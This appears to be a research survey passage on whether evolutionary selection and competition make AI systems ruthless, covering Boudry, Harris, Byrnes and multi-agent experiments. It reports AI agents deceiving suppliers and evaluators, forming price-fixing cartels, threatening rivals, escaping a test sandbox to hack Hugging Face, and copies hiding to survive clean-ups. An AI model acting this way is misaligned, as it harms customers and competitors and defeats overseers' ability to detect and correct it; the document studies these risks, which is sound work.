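The comparison with airlines has another weakness. Passengers have reason to choose safer planes because their own lives are at risk, but the buyer of a ruthless AI system may be safe while it cheats his competitors. Breeders have produced dogs that are loyal to their owners and vicious to strangers, and Boudry and Friederich accept that armies might select AI systems for lethality. Selective breeding of AI systems therefore makes them nice to outsiders only if the breeders want that or the law requires it.

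If AI systems copied themselves without human breeders supervising them and competed for computing power and money, Boudry and Friederich, like Hendrycks, would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral". A very intelligent system might instead plan its own descendants, and they think this would involve at least as much foresight as human breeding. But such a system could still plan ruthless descendants.

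### Fooling the breeder

A ruthless AI system might behave well whenever its developers were watching, but Boudry and Friederich argue that this can't explain how selfishness began, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. Selection could produce selfishness gradually only if each generation were a little more selfish and developers never managed to stop the trend. Boudry and Friederich had seen no convincing reason to expect that.

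*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a possible reason. In its model, each AI system designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each one gets. A system's long-run success depends on the success of its whole line of descendants. Because growth compounds, steady lines can outgrow erratic ones. A line that alternately quadruples and stays the same grows 1,024-fold in ten generations, while one that grows 2.2-fold every generation grows about 2,656-fold.

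Systems in the model don't necessarily get better at attracting computing power, because a good system may design bad successors. But if success has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of faithful copies, the population converges on the most successful design it can reach.

The most successful design may be a dishonest one. Suppose evaluators give a system 1 point for each unit of real ability, but can also be fooled into giving it points for ability it lacks. A system with 7 units of ability that fools them into adding 2 points scores 9, so it beats an honest system with 8 units and gets more computing power. This can happen even if no system wants to deceive anyone. Harris shows that, in the long run, selection favours both ability and deception.

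Harris suggests allocating computing power by how well systems perform on well-defined computational tasks, instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for flattery, but also any reward for kindness, which doesn't improve a score on a programming test. His model assumes that the systems don't adapt to people's behaviour, and it leaves out evaluators who get better at spotting deception. Boudry and Friederich are counting on developers to get better at this, so the result depends on whether deception improves faster than detection.

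### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper warning about "evolvable AI". The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces their distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry and Friederich had drawn nearly the same distinction. According to Stuff South Africa, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also accept that keeping control of reproduction makes a catastrophe less likely.

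They are much less confident that the control will last. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their main objection, which is that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, while developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs are far better than any human player and still as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so its obedience is weak evidence that people can control a system that can write software and spend money.

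Another objection is that anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has published it, and later users may breed it to be addictive, get past filters or attack others. Boudry agrees that this could do real harm, but blames the people doing the selecting, as one would blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. He adds that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan either, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will turn out the same. That may be true, but it also means that some breeders could make ruthless systems on purpose.

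The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites AI agents and keeps promising versions. Boudry replies that its human designers chose the programming tests that decide which versions survive, so the process is still breeding. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them, but the programs never left the simulation.

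If AI systems did escape, attempts to remove them could make them harder to remove, as antibiotics produce resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million copies of an escaped system, and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide:

| | Ordinary copies | Copies that hide | Share that hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
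| **After one clean-up** | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| **After two** | 100 | 250 | 71% |

Boudry accepts this argument, and thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites always need their hosts, while feral AI systems would need people only as long as people ran the power stations and computers.

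In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered a shorter version of Boudry's criticisms. Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but disastrous failures. For example, 1,000 test conversations have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. If the system has a million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem possible.

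*What Does AI Want?* continues Boudry's argument. He grants that developers probably can't see what is happening inside their systems and that this carries some risk, but he denies that today's language models have goals in the sense that animals do. He thinks a model that lies is imitating human liars, much as it might imitate a lover, and its survival doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. He says it will do nothing without a request. In the comments, one reader replies that AI agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods. Another cites an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents did far more than wait for the next request, even though evolution in the wild had not given them a drive to dominate.

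The two sides are closer on policy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments shouldn't wait for certainty. Boudry thinks such caution has often done more harm than good, as when fear of radiation kept countries burning coal instead of using nuclear power. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that before regulators can apply such controls, they need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require them.

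*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) lists Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those who warn about uncontrolled AI evolution, but Ramsey and Tao's paper is titled "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". Selection can do harm in other ways. For example, selecting for one trait can change another, as when charging agents for length made them less accurate in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulation. An AI population might likewise become dangerous without any of its members seeking power.

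### Ruthlessness without competition

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects ruthless AI even if AI systems never compete with each other. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A system could not run an innovative company for years by choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are realistic.

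One way AI systems gain abilities is by imitation. Developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do, and it then does the same. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way. Most people aren't ruthless, so systems that imitate them aren't either.

The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system aims for certain results and searches for actions that produce them. Suppose a hotel tells its AI manager to reduce the number of complaints. An imitator would do what good managers do, such as fixing the showers. A system that searched for the easiest way to get the result might remove the complaint form. Byrnes argues that such a search turns even harmless aims into ruthless ones. Under such a search, a system with a rule against lying would only try not to get caught, and one that aimed to make someone happy would have a reason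 to drug them.

Byrnes thinks imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asks whether they could build up new sciences, as humanity has. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that only testing ideas by their results would keep working for that long, and that the human writing the models started from would influence them less each century. He thinks either language models will change in this way or developers will replace them with AI that is already guided by consequences. In both cases he expects ruthlessness unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

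People are a counterexample, since they pursue results and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but says that evolution gave humans social instincts, and nobody yet knows how to give AI an equivalent. A commenter suggests that language models may already have absorbed something similar from human writing, which could guide what they learn later. A system that valued honesty would then have a reason to reject ideas that made it dishonest. But the commenter still thinks developers would probably create ruthless systems by accident unless they knew exactly what they were doing.

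If Byrnes is right, nobody will have built a kind AI system capable enough to compete with ruthless ones, so his argument is little evidence about whether kindness is a handicap. It does give some reason to think that developers could find kindness harder to build than ability, and that those who insisted on both would take longer.

### A small corner of possible designs

There is also reason for optimism even if kindness isn't competitive, because most possible AI designs will never exist. Ruthless systems might well win a contest for scarce resources among a huge number of equally intelligent systems picked at random from all possible designs, but developers are not holding that contest. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, so only a few companies can do it, and they mostly improve on designs they already have. Smaller developers often copy the leaders or train their models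 on the leaders' output.

Selection can only spread traits that some designs already have. If one design in 1,000 were ruthless, ten designs picked at random would have a 99 per cent chance of including no ruthless ones, while a million would include about 1,000. But real designs aren't picked at random, and ten models descended from the same ancestor may all share its faults. Exploring only a small range of designs therefore helps only if those designs are safe, and they may not be if Byrnes is right about how highly capable systems must learn.

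Developers could also create an open contest later, by giving large numbers of AI agents their own money or letting them spread across the internet. These agents could vary without new models, because the written instructions that guide a model's behavior are very easy to change. Agents that copied their instructions from one computer to the next could evolve while the underlying model stayed the same.

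## Experiments with competing AI agents

Several groups of researchers have let AI agents compete and watched which ones did well. Most of the agents were language models with a written instruction and a goal, such as scoring points or selling drinks. Whether the agents would meet the same rivals again strongly affected how ruthlessly they behaved and whether ruthlessness helped them.

### Repeated dealings

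In an early experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) tested whether cooperation would evolve over ten generations of AI agents that could donate resources to each other. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5. Selection may not have caused these changes, because a model might make its strategy more generous with each rewrite, regardless of which agents survive.

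Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments like Axelrod's. Six of them began with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten simple programs such as tit for tat. Players with higher scores got more copies in the next phase, and each tournament had five phases. The models knew how likely a match was to end after each round. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini:

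| Chance of ending after each round | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of OpenAI's model | Gemini's cooperative moves | OpenAI's cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | 2% | 96% |

A 75 per cent chance of ending means a *w* of 0.25, far below the two thirds that tit for tat needs. Gemini adapted by defecting almost every time. OpenAI's model kept cooperating, and in one case its stated reason was that cooperation might build trust if the game went on. The other eight survivors were copies of a suspicious version of tit for tat that defects in the first round, so no player that opened with cooperation lasted to the end.

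In longer matches, Gemini cooperated most of the time. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again about 99 times in 100. But in matches with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, it returned to cooperating only about one time in five after exploiting its opponent.

The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most forgiving of the three models. It cooperated 63 per cent of the time immediately after a betrayal, compared with 47 per cent for OpenAI's model and 9 per cent for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three. Forgiveness did Claude little harm here, probably because betrayals were rare, with all three models cooperating on more than 92 per cent of their moves.

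Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck may explain differences of one or two copies. Their rule for making copies also squared each player's relative score, which exaggerated small advantages. They used small models that are now old.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash again along with three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. Instead of choosing each move, the models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 players then evolved until only one of the three attitudes was left. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times for each of twelve combinations of model and prompt:

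| Aggressive players at the start | Moves that came out wrong | Aggressive victories expected by chance | Actual aggressive victories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

Without mistakes, aggression did worse than chance in every combination, even when aggressive players started with a large majority. The main reason was retaliation. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged about 1.06 points a round, and its cooperative ones averaged 2.32. Mistakes removed much of this disadvantage, but aggression still beat chance in only three of the twelve combinations for each starting mixture, all with Google's models.

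More careful planning helped the aggressive strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first aggressive strategies earned 61 per cent as much as its cooperative ones. After the model criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91 per cent as much. A model that plans better might therefore lose less by being ruthless.

The prompts specified each attitude, so these results show how well aggressive strategies do but not how often a model would choose them. Matches of 1,000 rounds also suit reciprocity unusually well. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues got a less hopeful result. When hundreds of agents learned from one another, newer models made the whole society worse off. The company that made a model also seems to matter, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports similar differences between Chinese laboratories.

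### Agents that read each other's programs

An opponent can read a program's code to see what it is designed to do, which isn't possible with a person. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play for them. Each program could read its opponent's code before moving. After every match, the agents saw the result and wrote new programs, ten times in all.

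Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compared three types of agent. The first tried to score as many points as possible without deceiving or exploiting anyone. The second was told to deceive whenever that helped. The third was told only to maximise its score, so it was free to cooperate or cheat. The researchers measured how each type scored against the others and used the scores to calculate which types would spread.

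In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. The agents' programs became simpler as they settled on strategies close to tit for tat. In the other game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour cost that player 2 points. The agents that cared only about their own score took over whatever the starting mixture. They displaced both the deceptive and the cooperative agents, so caring only about score was more useful than setting out to deceive.

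Visible code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation. One possible reason is that a fair but firm strategy is easy to write for the prisoner's dilemma but hard for a game with moving players. Language models also make mistakes when they read code. Given 239 prisoner's dilemma programs with their names and comments removed, the best model was right 88 per cent of the time about whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperator.

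### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents built on Gemini Pro that bid for shares of a limited resource. In the simplest case, the whole resource is worth 2 points to each of two agents, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. If each considers only the current round, both bid 0.5, get half the resource and end up with 0.5 points after subtracting their bids. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but end up with 0.9.

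Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round behaved selfishly. Agents learned to bid low when their instructions covered ten rounds, explained why low bids help everyone and told them to punish a high bid. In one match, an agent bid 0.1 and got 0.57 points, while its opponent bid 0.2 and got 1.13. The first agent kept its bid low because 0.57 was more than the 0.50 it had been getting. An agent trying to outscore its opponent would have had good reason to raise its bid.

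The instructions practically described tit for tat, so the experiment shows that the agents could carry out such a strategy, not that they would invent it. Their concern for joint profit also weakened as the last round approached. The bidders' gain came from the seller, who received a total of 0.2 points from them instead of 1, so agents that are nice to each other can still act as a cartel.

### Vending machines

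AI agents have formed cartels without anyone suggesting it. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised price-fixing in the competitive version, where several models run machines at the same location.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street and could email each other under human names. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that each had the goal of earning more than the others. All three paid $1.50 per drink. Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

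Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol because it considered the behavior competition rather than fraud. When Opus lowered its own price to $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty, but management never intervened. Opus was no gentler in the long run. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) reports that it formed cartels, lied to suppliers and betrayed other agents.

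The value of such a betrayal depends on how competitors respond. Suppose three machines share 90 customers a day, all of whom buy the cheapest drink. At $2.15, each machine makes a profit of $19.50 a day. A machine that undercuts the others by a cent makes $57.60 that day. If the others match its price the next day and go no lower, each machine makes $19.20 a day, so the one that cut its price first has gained $38.10 and loses only 30 cents a day afterward. But if a price war pushes the price down to $1.60, each makes $3 a day, and the first day's gain is gone within three days.

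Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later contest in which the models did not collude. Each model started with $500. The table gives the average amount of money it had at the end of six solo runs and four competitive ones:

| | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| **Grok 4.7** | $10,537 | $7,930 |

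GPT-6 Sol won three of the four contests. All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok concealed duplicate shipments. No honest model took part, so the contests can't show how much the deception helped. Sol was also the best at running a machine alone, so it may have won through ordinary business skill.

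### Bidding for contracts

Unlike a vending machine owner, who deals with the same rivals and suppliers for a year, a firm that bids once for a contract may never see the client again. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid in 50 simulated contests for such contracts. The client, played by GPT-4o, had only the information the bidders gave it. Another copy of GPT-4o was given the bidders' true abilities and counted their deceptions. After one session, each agent reviewed the result and rewrote its own instructions.

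These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception:

| | Contracts won before | Contracts won after | Deceptive turns before | Deceptive turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| **Grok 4** | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| **Kimi K2** | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
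| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Every model became more deceptive and won more contracts, but deception probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The agents already lied often when they were losing. After the rewrite, Grok was the least deceptive and still won twice as many contracts as DeepSeek. The agents may have learned to write more persuasive bids.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour honest strategies when rewriting their own instructions. Gemini then won every contract, though about 40 per cent of its turns were still deceptive. Qwen won all nine unfamiliar contests after learning to deceive, but 67 per cent after learning to favour honesty. Nine contests are very few, however, and honesty had little chance to help because the client could neither check claims nor remember who had lied.

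### Alliances and elimination

The board game Diplomacy is closer to a real struggle for power. Seven players negotiate in private, make alliances that nobody can enforce, and try to conquer most of Europe. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Meta had tried to make it honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea and then promised England protection there. Cicero's record shows that a program can win by dealing with allies, but its planning also helped, and the games included no equally skilled program that always kept its promises for comparison.

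In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) let 16 agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gather food, trade and attack each other. Agents without food died. The group made 11 or 12 trades when each agent needed 2 units of food a turn, 29 when each needed 5, and 8 when each needed 7. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation and extreme scarcity destroys it.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the harshest game lasted 20 turns instead of 60. The agents made about 0.2 trades a turn when food was easiest to get, 0.5 at moderate scarcity and 0.4 in the harshest game. The group was also no more violent when food was scarce. It made about 1.3 attacks a turn in the easiest games and about 1 in the harshest, though fewer agents were alive to attack. Most settings had only one run, so all of these patterns are uncertain. Pasichnyk also cites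 an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents attacked more than 80 per cent of the time when resources were scarce.

### Selection without strategy

In all the experiments described so far, the agents could reason about the contest. Pilgrim and colleagues prevented this. They gave 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sums with five-digit numbers to solve over 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their written instructions. They didn't know how the market paid them, received no feedback and remembered nothing.

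Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each mistake, and another charged them 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. An agent there loses an average of 215 units a round at 37 per cent accuracy and gains 70 at 94 per cent. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent as the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Agents that worked through a sum went bankrupt sooner than agents that guessed. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

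Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without money in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but with only ten runs this could have been chance. Rewriting alone may therefore have made the instructions favour more careful work. If so, this effect accounts for part of the improvement in the market with fines, and selection in the other market had to overcome it.

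An agent that takes money for worthless answers is selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense, but none of these agents was trying to gain at the customer's expense. The market paid for wrong answers, so agents that gave them cheaply lasted longer. The same process made agents more useful when mistakes were expensive. It could presumably also favour honesty or deceit, depending on which of them customers detected and paid for, but the experiment gave the agents no opportunity to deceive or attack each other.

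### Training for sales, votes and attention

Companies can also select for success when they train a model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters or readers chose between two messages, and training made the model more likely to write like the winner. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The second column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement:

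| | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Although the models were instructed to be truthful, deception increased in five of the six cases. In one, the trained model claimed that a case for a sports watch was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

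The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off between success and honesty look clearer than it is. Its abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The percentage increases also start from low levels. For example, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189 per cent, which meant about three more false posts in every hundred.

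Most of the success must have come from something other than deception. After training, about three more of Llama's sales pitches per thousand were deceptive, but it won 59 more contests per thousand than it would have with no improvement. Even if each extra deception had turned a defeat into a victory, deception would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. On social media, Llama became both more successful and less deceptive. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. A seller who trained a model this way and removed the false messages might therefore keep most of the benefit, though El and Zou did not test that.

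### From toy settings to real ones

The simulations leave out much of what restrains ruthless people and much of what makes them dangerous. Simulated suppliers can't sue and simulated customers can't warn their friends unless the researchers have programmed them to. The winner of a prisoner's dilemma tournament can't use its points to buy weapons or change the rules. The models were also trained on a lot of writing about such games, so they may play tit for tat because that writing describes it as a winning strategy. They may lie to a supplier because the scenario resembles a test in which no real person would suffer.

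Performance in a simulation can also be a poor guide to performance outside it. GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of selling drinks with an average of more than $15,000. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a contest in which Andon Labs gave real money to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and to Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a rival's business, Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177.

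The contest is weak evidence about whether ruthless businesses do better. It lasted seventy-seven hours, which is too short to build or ruin a reputation. Its rules also prevented some of the easiest ways to cheat by banning unsolicited sales messages and requiring easy refunds.

Agents outside a toy setting may also find opponents nobody assigned them. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had worked together in the attack.
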